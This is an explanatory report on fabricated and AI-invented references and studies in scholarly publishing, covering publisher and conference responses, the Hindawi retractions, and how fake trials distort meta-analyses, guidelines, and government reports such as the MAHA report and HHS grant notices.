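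Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). They have good reason to doubt it, since Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv received 3,353 invented references in August 2025. Even if each of the papers involved had three, arXiv would have had to issue bans over more than 1,100 papers that month.

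On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it. Monthly submissions then roughly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

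Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed growth. Submissions can also keep growing under the cap, since it does not affect people who post one or two papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to the submitter, not every author, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

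Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap on submissions ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators can spare, just when AI lets researchers get from a question to a result in days. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. The objection is fair, because the number of papers someone posts is poor evidence of whether the research took place. A paper mill with 100 customers could have each submit one paper and never reach the cap.

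The language-technology conference ACL penalised papers rather than their authors. In a final check of papers already accepted for its 2026 meeting, it found more than 100 that cited nonexistent works. Software flagged possible problems, and experts confirmed them by hand. ACL rejected all of these papers, regardless of whether a person or an LLM had invented the references, while acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. It later decided that the authors would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

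NeurIPS was more lenient than ACL about the 53 papers with fabricated citations in its 2025 proceedings. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, mocked the idea that such citations are not necessarily a big deal. Unlike NeurIPS, ACL found the fabricated references before publication and could leave the papers out.

### How a journal investigates

After publication, the journal's editor normally decides whether to correct or retract a paper, often with help from the publisher's research integrity staff. Suppose a reader points out that the registration number in the sepsis paper belongs to another trial. The editor asks the authors to explain and may then ask for the ethics approval and patient records. If their answers don't resolve the problem, the editor writes to the hospital, which can compare the paper with its own files. Any of these steps can take months,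 because the authors may not reply and the hospital may have to set up a committee.

The journal has to decide whether readers can rely on the paper, while the hospital has to decide whether somebody committed misconduct, which requires evidence of what that person knew or intended. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct is a matter for institutions, not for journals or publishers. An editor who waits for the institution's verdict may therefore leave a paper unretracted long after losing confidence in it.

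COPE tried to discourage such waiting when it revised its guidelines in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should retract a paper as soon as they are convinced that it is seriously flawed or misleading, even if the authors are uncooperative or their institution has not finished investigating. The grounds for retraction now include authorship that nobody can verify, use of a paper mill, undisclosed AI involvement and citation manipulation. According to ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, the inclusion of citation manipulation should give editors more confidence to act.

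If an investigation will take several months, COPE recommends publishing an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while the journal decides. COPE set no deadline for retraction because cases vary too much, according to its chair, Nancy Chescheir. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has exposed many unreliable papers, called this too vague. He thinks a retraction notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision to retract, but it can now take many months. Some publishers take years just to open an investigation.

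Retracting even a short article with obvious faults can take months. In May 2026, the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in their own journal. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. One person could have looked up all 31 in an afternoon. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for more details and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers did not resolve the problem.

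### The Hindawi retractions

Investigating each author in this way is impractical when one publisher has thousands of suspect papers. Hindawi, an open-access publisher, faced that problem after the US publisher Wiley bought it for $298 million in January 2021. Hindawi charged authors a fee per published paper and was growing quickly through special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme. An outside researcher proposed the theme and, as guest editor, could choose reviewers and accept papers.

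A paper mill that controlled or impersonated one guest editor could publish dozens of papers in a few months, and the journal's regular editors might never read them. Hindawi earned more when a special issue accepted more papers, so it had a financial reason not to check them closely.

Outside researchers exposed much of the problem on PubPeer, where they reported Hindawi papers with tortured phrases, irrelevant citations and content that did not fit the special issue. Hindawi's staff then traced connections between papers and found groups of editors and reviewers manipulating peer review together. In September 2022, Hindawi and Wiley announced the first 511 retractions, from 16 journals.

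Wiley suspended Hindawi's special issues from October 2022 to January 2023. In March 2023 Clarivate, the company that runs Web of Science, dropped 19 Hindawi journals from the index, and in May Wiley closed four of the worst-affected journals. Hindawi retracted more than 9,600 papers that year, and Wiley announced in December that it would stop using the Hindawi name. By May 2024 total retractions had passed 11,300, and Wiley was closing another 19 journals, not all because of fraud.

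The suspension cost Wiley about $9 million in revenue in a single quarter. In December 2023, Wiley expected to lose another $35 million to $40 million that financial year. These sums are mostly business that Hindawi lost, and they are large for a company that Wiley had bought for $298 million. Such losses give publishers a commercial reason to check guest editors before papers appear.

The retraction notices were nearly identical. Each listed possible signs of manipulation, such as incoherent text and inappropriate citations, and stated that Hindawi had not investigated whether the authors knew about any manipulation. This let the company warn readers without proving misconduct in each of 11,300 papers, but it left honest authors under suspicion. COPE now advises journals to state when a paper is one of a group affected by the same manipulation. It also recommends that journals offer authors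 who may not have been involved a fresh review before publishing the notice.

Hindawi is no longer the only publisher to have retracted papers in bulk. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* describes a smaller case at another large publisher. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on the blog of the open-access publisher MDPI, attributes 43% of the 2025 retractions it examined to paper mills or compromised peer review. Neither category shows how many of the papers came from an LLM, and paper-mill notices seldom establish who or what wrote the text, so retraction counts are a poor measure of AI-generated fabrication.

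About 8,200 of Hindawi's 2023 retractions involved at least one author in China. China's education ministry responded in late 2023 by telling universities to declare their retracted papers from the previous three years and investigate possible misconduct. In 2025 China's highest court called on lower courts to crack down on paper mills, and Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that China was intensifying its crackdown on misconduct. Governments and employers can impose penalties that journals cannot, including dismissal, and they control the promotion rules that lead researchers to use paper mills.

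### Citations after retraction

Retraction works only if later authors notice it. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction. The citing authors acknowledged the retraction in only 722 of them (5.4%). Authors generally kept citing the papers in much the same way as before, though older retracted papers gradually fell out of use.

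Some of these authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, and others may have used a saved copy or found the paper on a site that did not display the warning. Mo and colleagues report an average delay of 34 months, which makes this more likely because by then others have already saved and cited the paper. An expression of concern in the first few months could reach readers sooner, but only if databases displayed it.

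### Correction, retraction or misconduct

Most retractions at Hindawi concerned papers that were untrustworthy as a whole. An otherwise sound paper with one nonexistent reference is a harder case, and editors disagree about how to handle it. The *Journal of Science Communication* (JCOM), which has one of the strictest policies, promises to reject, withdraw or retract any manuscript with fabricated references as soon as it finds them. It describes this as protecting the scholarly record, not as punishment.

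| Who | Response to a reference that does not exist |
|---|---|
| JCOM | Reject, withdraw or retract the paper |
| ACL | Reject the paper, even after accepting it |
| Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former medical journal editors | Retract the paper |
| Taylor & Francis | Return the manuscript to the authors, and usually reject it if the problem affects more than a small share of references or seriously damages the paper |
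| Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit | Retract if the reference is central to the conclusions, otherwise correct |
| David Resnik, US National Institutes of Health | Decide by the role the citation plays in supporting the results |

Bauchner and Rivara argue, in part, that authors might check their references more carefully if they expected a retraction. Some Retraction Watch readers went further. One often finds invented references when reviewing, takes them as proof that the authors neither read the works they cite nor wrote the paper, and keeps a private blacklist of names. Another objected to calling it an "honest mistake" when authors paste in AI output without checking it.

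The case for leniency is that most of these papers contain very few false references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the papers with one or two are probably honest mistakes by authors who did not verify what an AI tool gave them. Retracting every paper in which Topaz's team found a false reference would mean 2,810 retractions, while retracting only those with three or more would mean 246. The number of false references is a crude test, though, because one invented trial in a review can matter more than five invented works in an introduction.

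Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines* offers a workflow based on COPE's guidance. The workflow reserves correction for small errors that do not affect the conclusions and do not involve misconduct. A fabricated reference that is incidental to the paper would easily meet the first condition. The second depends on whether the author who failed to check it was merely careless or was reckless, and, as Hoch points out, journals leave that judgement to institutions. If an institution opened a full inquiry into every unchecked reference, it would have little time to investigate more serious fabrication, such as invented patients.

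Retraction can also harm readers in a way its supporters tend to overlook. If the sepsis team really treated 200 patients, retracting the paper over a reference in its introduction signals to doctors that they should disregard a real result, and systematic reviewers would probably leave out the trial. Readers can't easily distinguish a retraction used as punishment from one issued because the findings are false. The better response is to correct the reference and ask for the trial data, since the authors have shown that they do not always check their work.

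Correction can fail too. The bowel surgery article got a list of real references only on its author's third attempt, and by then it was hard to believe that the article had been based on the works it cited. When an author cannot explain where the claims came from, the problem is more serious than a faulty bibliography, and retraction is reasonable even without proof of intent.

The number of affected papers would by itself make universal retraction difficult. Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central papers from August 2025 contained 8,140 invented references. If each affected paper had 1.4, the average in Topaz's audit, about 5,700 papers from that month would need retracting. All publishers together issued nearly 14,000 retraction notices in all of 2023, when Hindawi's retractions peaked. Journals could apply a strict rule to new manuscripts much more easily, because authors can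 fix the references and resubmit.

### Checking references before review

Topaz's team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it was investing in technology and specialist staff for this purpose, and PLOS was "exploring options" for screening across all its journals. Automated checkers flag too many genuine references for a journal to reject manuscripts on their results alone. However, ACL's experience shows that software followed by human checking can work for a large conference.

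One Retraction Watch reader proposed that authors submit only the DOI of each work they cite, the permanent identifier that most journals assign to their papers, and that the publisher fetch the title and author names from a central database. Academic search tools that insert references from a database prevent invented references in much the same way. An invented paper would no longer look plausible in print, though an author could still give the wrong DOI, and older books and reports often have none.

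Topaz's team found that one publisher's rate of fabricated references was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals in the audit. Topaz declined to name the publisher, arguing that rates are misleading unless adjusted for the number and type of papers each publisher produces, but said the problem was concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers. The audit covered only open-access papers, so it cannot show whether subscription journals do better.

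New checks would not address the affected papers already in print, and publishers had taken no action on nearly all of these when Topaz's team looked. The team also wants publishers to screen their back catalogues, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. It asks databases of retractions and other integrity problems to add a category for fabricated references, so that cases can be counted. It also wants indexing services to attach warnings to the papers' records, so that people who find an affected paper through a search see the problem before citing it.

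## From fabricated studies to systematic reviews and guidelines

A database warning matters most to systematic reviewers, who may otherwise pool a fabricated trial with genuine ones. A doctor who reads a fabricated trial may doubt it or forget it, but in a meta-analysis a formula sets the trial's influence, regardless of whether the trial took place.

### How one false trial changes a pooled result

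Suppose three genuine trials of a sepsis drug each report a risk ratio of 1.00, meaning that patients who got the drug died as often as those who did not. Meta-analysts work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, which here is 0, and its standard error, which measures how much chance could have shifted the result. Each trial has a standard error of 0.20, which corresponds to about 230 patients per trial if 30% of untreated patients die.

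A forger then publishes a fourth trial with 45% fewer deaths (a risk ratio of 0.55, or a log risk ratio of −0.60). The forger claims about 660 patients, which gives a standard error of 0.15.

The standard method weights each trial by 1 divided by its squared standard error. Each genuine trial gets a weight of 1/0.20² = 25 and the fabricated one gets 1/0.15² = 44.4, which is 37% of the total of 119.4. The pooled log risk ratio is

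(3 × 25 × 0 + 44.4 × (−0.60)) / 119.4 = −0.223,

which is a risk ratio of 0.80. Its standard error is 1/√119.4, or 0.091, so the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.96. A useless drug now appears to prevent a fifth of deaths, and the result is statistically significant. Real researchers have to find and treat every patient who adds to their trial's weight, while a forger only has to type a larger number.

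This calculation assumes that all four trials estimate the same true effect. Many reviewers instead use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials, perhaps because some hospitals treat sicker patients. The model estimates the variance between trials, called τ², and adds it to each trial's own variance, so each trial's weight becomes 1/(SE² + τ²). Here, τ² is 0.081 using the DerSimonian–Laird method, which is widely used. The fabricated trial's share of the weight falls to 28%, and the pooled risk ratio is 0.85, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.18, so the result is no longer significant.

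The model helped only because the forger claimed such a large effect. A more careful forger might claim 1,740 patients and a risk ratio of 0.79 (a log risk ratio of −0.24, with a standard error of 0.08). The four results would then differ no more than expected by chance, so the estimate of τ² would be zero and both models would give the same significant result.

| Trials pooled | Model | Fabricated trial's share of the weight | Pooled risk ratio (95% interval) |
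|---|---|---|---|
| Three genuine trials | Either | None | 1.00 (0.80 to 1.25) |
| The same, plus a fabricated trial claiming 45% fewer deaths | Common effect | 37% | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) |
| The same four trials | Random effects | 28% | 0.85 (0.61 to 1.18) |
| Three genuine trials, plus a larger fabricated trial claiming 21% fewer deaths | Either | 68% | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.97) |

A random-effects model can also give a small fabricated trial more influence, because adding the same τ² to every trial's variance evens out the weights. If a large genuine trial has a standard error of 0.05 and a small fabricated one has a standard error of 0.30, the fabricated trial gets about 3% of their combined weight in a common-effect model, but 33% in a random-effects model with a τ² of 0.08.

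### Removing retracted trials from real reviews

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, tested how much retracted trials had changed real meta-analyses. They started with 1,330 randomised trials retracted by November 2024 and traced citations to 847 systematic reviews that had pooled them. They reproduced each meta-analysis from the original data, to within about 0.01 of the published result, then reran it without the retracted trials.

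Removing the retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16.0% of them, reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4%, and did both in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses of few studies were more vulnerable, with the odds of a reversal 2.6 times as high for those with 10 studies as for those with 20 or more.

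These percentages apply only to meta-analyses known to contain a retracted trial, so the 16% figure does not describe medical meta-analyses in general. Journals had retracted those trials for various reasons, not only fabrication. Removing a sound trial can also make a result lose significance, because fewer patients remain. Removing sound trials of similar size for comparison would show how much of the 16% comes from bad data and how much from having less data. Smaller samples are less likely to explain the reversals, although a pooled effect close to zero can easily change direction.

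The same study found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from the 68 worst-affected reviews. In these reviews, removing the retracted trials reversed the effect, and the effect was statistically significant before the removal, after it, or both.

Review authors rarely correct their reviews after a trial they included is retracted. Mo and colleagues cite a figure of 5% of reviews. A guideline panel could therefore check a review for retraction notices, find none, and still rely on a pooled result that includes a retracted trial.

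### How many reviews use paper-mill studies

VITALITY does not show how common contamination is, because it began with trials known to be bad. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, instead started with 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences from 2013 to 2024 and compared their reference lists with 10,409 papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products. They found that 512 reviews cited at least one of these papers.

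They then read these reviews and counted one as contaminated if it included a mill paper in a meta-analysis or, if it had no meta-analysis, cited a mill paper as supporting evidence in the results. They found 299 contaminated reviews, or 0.15%. Of these, 256 had used a single mill paper and one had used 13.

The study's preprint, *Citation Contamination of Systematic Review Literature in the Life Sciences*, reported 179 contaminated reviews out of 100,000, or 0.179%. The published study covered twice as many reviews and an extra year, so its lower rate of 0.15% does not mean that contamination declined. The definition of contamination affects the rate even more, since counting every review that merely cites a mill paper would raise the published figure to 0.26%.

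The number of contaminated reviews grew from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024. Tang and Cai suggest that the fall may be temporary, because journals have not yet identified and retracted many of the newer mill papers. Cancer research had the most contaminated reviews (48), while pharmacology and environmental science had 13 each.

The 0.15% is a minimum because it includes only retracted papers. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted only 28.7% of suspected mill papers. If reviews used the unretracted ones just as often, the rate would be about 0.5%, and higher still if most mill papers remain undetected. Even so, a randomly chosen systematic review is unlikely to include a paper-mill study, probably partly because mills favour laboratory studies of genes and cancer cells, which reviews of treatments seldom pool.

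About a third of the citations of mill papers in the contaminated reviews (124 of 385) came after the mill paper had been retracted. Review teams could have avoided most of these by checking their reference lists against a retraction database just before publication, though some retractions may have come too late. The remaining citations were in reviews that appeared before there was a retraction notice.

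### Retracted papers in guidelines

Some guidelines cite retracted papers directly. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the references in 20,553 guidelines with a list of 63,047 retracted publications. They report that 487 guidelines (2.4%) cited at least one.

This rate is much higher than the one for reviews, partly because the researchers counted any citation of a paper retracted for any reason. A long guideline may also cite hundreds of works. The abstract's counts of citations before and after retraction do not quite add up, but the most worrying group is the 107 guidelines that cited papers retracted more than five years earlier.

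Besançon and colleagues manually checked 42 of the citations made after the cited paper was retracted. None of the guidelines acknowledged the retraction, and only two expressed any doubt about the paper's methods or conclusions. Most cited the papers as background or to support a claim or recommendation. The researchers could not find retraction notices for four of the papers marked as retracted, so the true number of affected guidelines may be somewhat lower.

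### The Pharmakon network

Retraction lists omit papers that journals have never investigated. One group of these listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, supposedly based in Dhaka, Bangladesh, as an author's institution or a funder. No such research network existed, and Retraction Watch describes the operation as an authorship-for-sale scheme.

According to *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026), an academic complained on Twitter in March 2022 that somebody had plagiarised one of their papers. Investigators noticed that the suspect article's corresponding author had given two almost identical Hotmail addresses, and that a standard registry of research organisations did not list the article's funder. They searched the full text of other papers for the funder's name and found it in none published before 2019, but in at least 138 publications from 12 publishers,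 including Elsevier and Springer Nature, between 2019 and 2022.

The network had advertised on social media for contributions to "special issues". Signatories to the papers gave affiliations in 40 countries. Most named real universities or companies, but 22% of the organisations were places such as hotels, conferences and private addresses. One graduate student was an author of every paper and had a public record of 343 peer reviews, far more than expected at that career stage. McIntosh and colleagues suspect that members used their positions as reviewers and editors to get papers accepted. They could not establish everyone's motives, and some authors may not have known what the others were doing.

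The student left the University of Hong Kong in 2022. By late 2025, journals had retracted only three of the papers. The 120 papers the researchers analysed had received 7,042 citations, an average of 59 each, although the researchers' paper gives the average as 51.

In August 2026, McIntosh's analysis of nearly 2,000 of the network's publications, *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, found that policy documents had cited 57 of them (about 3%), clinical guidelines 12 (about 0.6%) and patents 480 (about 24%). Of 278 authors McIntosh traced, more than 90% kept publishing after the network was exposed, and 23% were linked to a grant.

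The jump from 120 publications to nearly 2,000 needs explaining, since the network had supposedly stopped. Earlier counts also differ slightly. *How a Questionable Research Network Manipulated Scholarly Publishing*, by McIntosh, Draux and colleagues, reports 123 articles, while Digital Science's *taxpayers money awarded to researchers associated with fictitious network* (2025) reports more than 120 publications.

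| Count | Publications | Authors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntosh, Draux and colleagues, search of January 2025 | 123 | 361 | Articles naming the network, without notices, articles where only a reviewer named it, or those with more than 25 authors |
| Digital Science, September 2025 | More than 120 | 331 | Publications listing the network, 2019–2022 |
| McIntosh and colleagues, search of January 2026 | 120 | 312 | As in the first row, but only certain types of publication, with duplicate author profiles merged |
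| McIntosh, August 2026 | Nearly 2,000 | 278 traced | Probably a much wider set of papers by people connected with the network |

The small differences come from exclusion rules. The January 2026 search, for example, found 140 documents. The researchers removed two retraction notices, 12 documents of other types, four that only a reviewer had linked to the network, and two with very long author lists, which left 120. They also merged duplicate author profiles in the database, which reduced 319 profiles to 312 people.

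Exclusion rules only remove documents, so they cannot explain an increase from 140 to nearly 2,000. Retraction Watch reports that every paper in the larger set had a coauthor who listed the network as an affiliation, but this is hard to reconcile with a full-text search that found the network's name in only 140 documents. The larger set more likely includes other work by the same authors. Nearly a quarter of its papers were linked to grants, which also suggests it contains a good deal of real research.

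If so, the 12 papers cited in guidelines may not be fabricated. Buying authorship is dishonest, but somebody may still have done the work. Many of the original 120 were probably review articles, which the network had advertised for and which contain no original patient data to fabricate. The analysis therefore shows only that work by people linked to a discredited network reaches guidelines.

### From a citation to a recommendation

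A count of guidelines affected by retracted or fabricated studies gives each guideline the same weight, whether or not its recommendations depend on those studies. One panel might cite a retracted study for the number of people who get sepsis each year, and its treatment advice would be the same without that study. Another might recommend a drug because of a pooled estimate that depends on a fabricated trial.

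In January 2023, a US government rule added uterine cancers to the illnesses covered by the health programme for people exposed to the attacks on the World Trade Center. Tang and Cai found that the rule cited a review that had used at least five retracted papers from paper mills. They did not examine whether those papers had changed the review's conclusions or whether the decision depended on the review. The agency might have reached the same decision on other evidence.

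To show that a suspect study influenced a recommendation, someone has to remove the study and check whether the recommendation still stands. VITALITY recalculated the results of reviews without suspect studies, but it did not reconsider the advice in the 157 guideline documents. A changed estimate need not change that advice, because guideline panels also weigh side effects, cost and what patients want.

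Unlike a fabricated study, an invented reference gives a meta-analyst no results to pool unless somebody also invents them. It can still mislead a guideline panel that repeats a claim from a review article, where fabricated references are more common. According to CIDRAP, Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, said that guideline developers cannot know that the evidence they rely on does not exist.

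### The beta-blocker trials

A case from before generative AI shows how a recommendation can depend on unreliable trials. Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery strains the heart, so doctors hoped that giving patients these drugs around the time of an operation would reduce heart attacks and deaths.

The most encouraging evidence came from a series of Dutch trials called DECREASE, led by the cardiologist Don Poldermans. In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology strongly recommended beta-blockers for several groups of patients, including those having high-risk surgery. Poldermans chaired the group that wrote the guideline.

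POISE, a much larger trial published in 2008, had already produced contrary evidence. It gave the beta-blocker metoprolol or a placebo to 8,351 patients. The drug prevented heart attacks, but 3.1% of the patients who took it died, compared with 2.3% of those on placebo, and strokes were about twice as common. The guideline attributed the harm to POISE's high dose, which patients first received only hours before surgery, whereas DECREASE had used lower doses and started them earlier. This explanation was reasonable if the DECREASE results were real.

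In 2011 Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam dismissed Poldermans after an inquiry found fictitious data and missing patient consent in his research. He admitted carelessness but denied acting deliberately. *Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade* (Bouri et al., 2014) then pooled trials from outside the DECREASE series. In nine trials with 10,529 patients, starting a beta-blocker before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27% (95% interval 1% to 60%).

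The guideline changed slowly. In August 2013, the European society and its American counterparts said that doctors should not start the drugs routinely. The society's new guideline in 2014, nearly three years after the dismissal, said only that doctors "may" consider starting them in selected patients, and that people already taking them should continue. Because journals had not retracted the main DECREASE trials, a panel that checked only for retraction notices would have had no reason to leave them out.

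The number of deaths caused by the recommendation is disputed. Two of Bouri's coauthors, Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, suggested in a January 2014 *European Heart Journal* article that it might have caused 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The journal took the article down soon after publication.

Such an estimate depends on how many patients started a beta-blocker because of the guideline, how many of them died, and how many of those deaths the drug caused. Nobody knows reliably how many patients started because of the guideline, since some doctors prescribed the drugs before 2009 and others ignored the advice. The number of deaths the drug caused is also very uncertain. If the drug raises the risk of death by 27%, it accounts for 0.27/1.27, or about 21%, of deaths among those who start it. At the ends of the confidence interval, the share would be 1% or 38%. The estimate of harm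 could therefore vary almost fortyfold even if the other two numbers were known exactly.

POISE also dominates the pooled result, so the 27% may not apply to patients who started on a low dose weeks before surgery, an approach that few trustworthy trials tested. The evidence justifies withdrawing a strong recommendation, since no reliable trials showed that the drugs saved lives, but it does not support a precise death toll.

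### Checking trials before pooling them

Reviewers could have scrutinised the DECREASE trials more closely without waiting for an inquiry. INSPECT-SR, the set of 21 checks by Wilkinson and colleagues, is meant to help them do this. The checks cover four areas: notices and comments published since the paper appeared, the conduct and oversight of the trial, the paper's text and figures, and the results. A reviewer completes the checks, judges how serious the concerns are in each area, and then judges the trial as a whole.

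A reviewer assessing the fabricated sepsis trial of 660 patients would first look for a retraction or an expression of concern, then check whether the authors registered the trial before recruiting anyone and whether the registered plan matches the paper. The reviewer might then ask how one hospital found 660 suitable patients in six months, whether the same tables appear in another paper, and whether the percentages are possible for groups of that size. A 45% fall in deaths would also be suspicious when three other trials found no fall, although a surprising result can be true.

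Only 249 of VITALITY's 1,330 retracted trials (18.7%) were registered, so checking for registration would have raised doubts about most of them. But many honest older trials were not registered either, because journals began to require it only in the mid-2000s. Without the registration rate among sound trials of the same age, it is hard to know how well the check separates good trials from bad.

The main drawback of these checks is the time they take. If two reviewers each spend two hours on every trial, a review of 20 trials needs 80 extra hours, not counting the time spent writing to authors and waiting for replies. Different teams may also repeat the work, since several reviews often include the same trial. A shared public record of completed checks would save much of this effort, but it would also publish doubts about named researchers who may have done nothing wrong.

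Excluding a genuine trial by mistake also weakens a review. In the sepsis example, dropping one of the three genuine trials would widen the pooled interval from 0.80–1.25 to 0.76–1.32. Genuine trials from poorly funded hospitals would be excluded more often if honest teams there write vaguer reports or cannot produce old records. Reviewers may also be quicker to doubt a trial whose result they dislike. They can guard against this by deciding which concerns will exclude a trial before they see the results, and by having someone who does not know the results do as many of the checks as possible.

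Reviewers who suspect that a trial was fabricated can publish the pooled result with and without it, even if they can't prove fabrication. A guideline panel that saw a risk ratio of 0.80 with the trial and 1.00 without it would know that the whole case for the sepsis drug came from that trial, and could ask for the trial's patient records before recommending anything.

Those records may expose a careful forgery that INSPECT-SR would miss, because its checks rely mostly on what the authors have published. Carlisle's audit at *Anaesthesia* found false data far more often in trials with patient records than in those without.

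## Fabricated evidence in government reports and regulatory disputes

Officials often cite papers directly instead of relying on a systematic review. A meta-analyst needs a paper's results, so they will usually notice if the paper doesn't exist, but someone drafting a government report can take a reference from a chatbot without ever opening the paper.

### The MAHA report on children's health

In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on the causes of chronic disease in American children. The commission considered four possible causes: ultra-processed food, environmental chemicals, inactivity and stress, and too much medication. The report had 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*.

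A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. The reporters used simple checks: they wrote to the listed authors, tried the links, looked through the journals' tables of contents and searched for the titles. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a study of teenage anxiety, replied that she had worked on the subject but had not written that paper. Two studies of drug advertising and children's prescriptions were missing from the journals named. A search for the exact title of a study on asthma drugs returned only the MAHA report itself.

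The reporters also found miscitations. The commission cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but a statistician on that review said it had not looked at therapy. A study cited as evidence about screens and children's sleep had tested college students. Harold Farber, the asthma paper's supposed author, had done similar research, but it used data from 2011 to 2015 on one public insurance programme in Texas. Farber said that research could not support a claim about the whole country in 2025.

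According to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected*, the White House blamed "formatting issues" for the errors in the report's references and did not confirm that anyone had used AI. Bad formatting can explain a broken link, but not a paper that its listed author denies writing. HealthDay reports that *The Washington Post* found references that appeared to be AI-generated. The false references look like an LLM's work because they combine plausible titles with real journals and, in several cases, real researchers in the field.

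The administration removed the seven references, and a health department spokesperson told NOTUS that the substance of the report had not changed. NOTUS later reported new errors in the updated version.

The false references supported claims about what was making children ill, and the reporters did not link any of them to a particular policy. The commission planned to publish its strategy separately, in August. But if the commission could remove the studies behind a claim without changing the claim, as the spokesperson's reply suggests, those studies had probably not led it to the claim.

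### A consultants' report in Australia

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. From December 2024 to June 2025, Deloitte compared the framework's computer system with the policy and rules it was supposed to apply, according to DEWR (2025). The review cost A$440,000 (about US$290,000).

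Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed false references in the published report and alerted the media. Newsday (2025) reports that Deloitte had cited academic papers that did not exist and quoted a passage that was not in the federal court judgment it named. The invented quotation was potentially more harmful than a false background reference, because officials might rely on a judge's words to decide how the law allows them to treat a claimant.

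Deloitte revised the report in September and agreed to a partial refund. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department. DEWR describes the revision as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which implies that the findings and recommendations stayed the same. As with the MAHA report, the authors could replace their evidence without changing their conclusions. That is less surprising here because the main evidence was Deloitte's own examination of the computer system, and academic papers could not have shown whether the software followed the rules.

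### Grant conditions for preventing teenage pregnancy

A 2026 case in the United States comes closer to showing false references behind an official decision. In June, Kennedy's Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new conditions for grants under the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. Every recipient would have to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how healthy bodies function. The funding notices had seven footnotes supporting this idea.

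Two counties and two organisations sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up all seven references. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) summarises her sworn statement. Two of the articles appeared to be made up. Three others had real authors but had never appeared in the journals named. Talmor found similar articles, but they did not support the claims. HHS had cited one for a point about adolescents' sexual decisions, but it concerned infections among adults with several partners. The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two references.

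These references mattered because Congress had reserved 75% of the programme's money for approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS admitted in the same notice that there was a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. Crosscheck, a small news site, points out that the fabrications occurred where the law required evidence and none existed. This pattern could reflect either intent or carelessness. LLMs invent more references on subjects with few real papers, so an official who asked a chatbot in good faith for studies of body literacy would be especially likely to get false ones.

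On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the cited studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions", and called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy until the court reaches a final ruling.

The false references were only part of the case. In the opinion, Cooper accepted that HHS may hold its own views on teenage pregnancy, but not that it may impose conditions that Congress did not intend or that HHS has not reasonably explained. According to Common Dreams, Cooper also cited evidence, which HHS had not rebutted, that abstinence-only programmes generally do not work.

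Blocking the policy did not restore the existing grants. HHS had ended nearly all of them, worth about $67 million, and Cooper did not order it to reinstate them because it was unclear whether the court had the power to do so, K-12 Dive reports. The plaintiffs allege that the new conditions led to the terminations, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. HHS already favoured abstinence, so it might well have imposed the same conditions without the false references. The references made the decision look better supported than it was, but there is no evidence that they prompted it.

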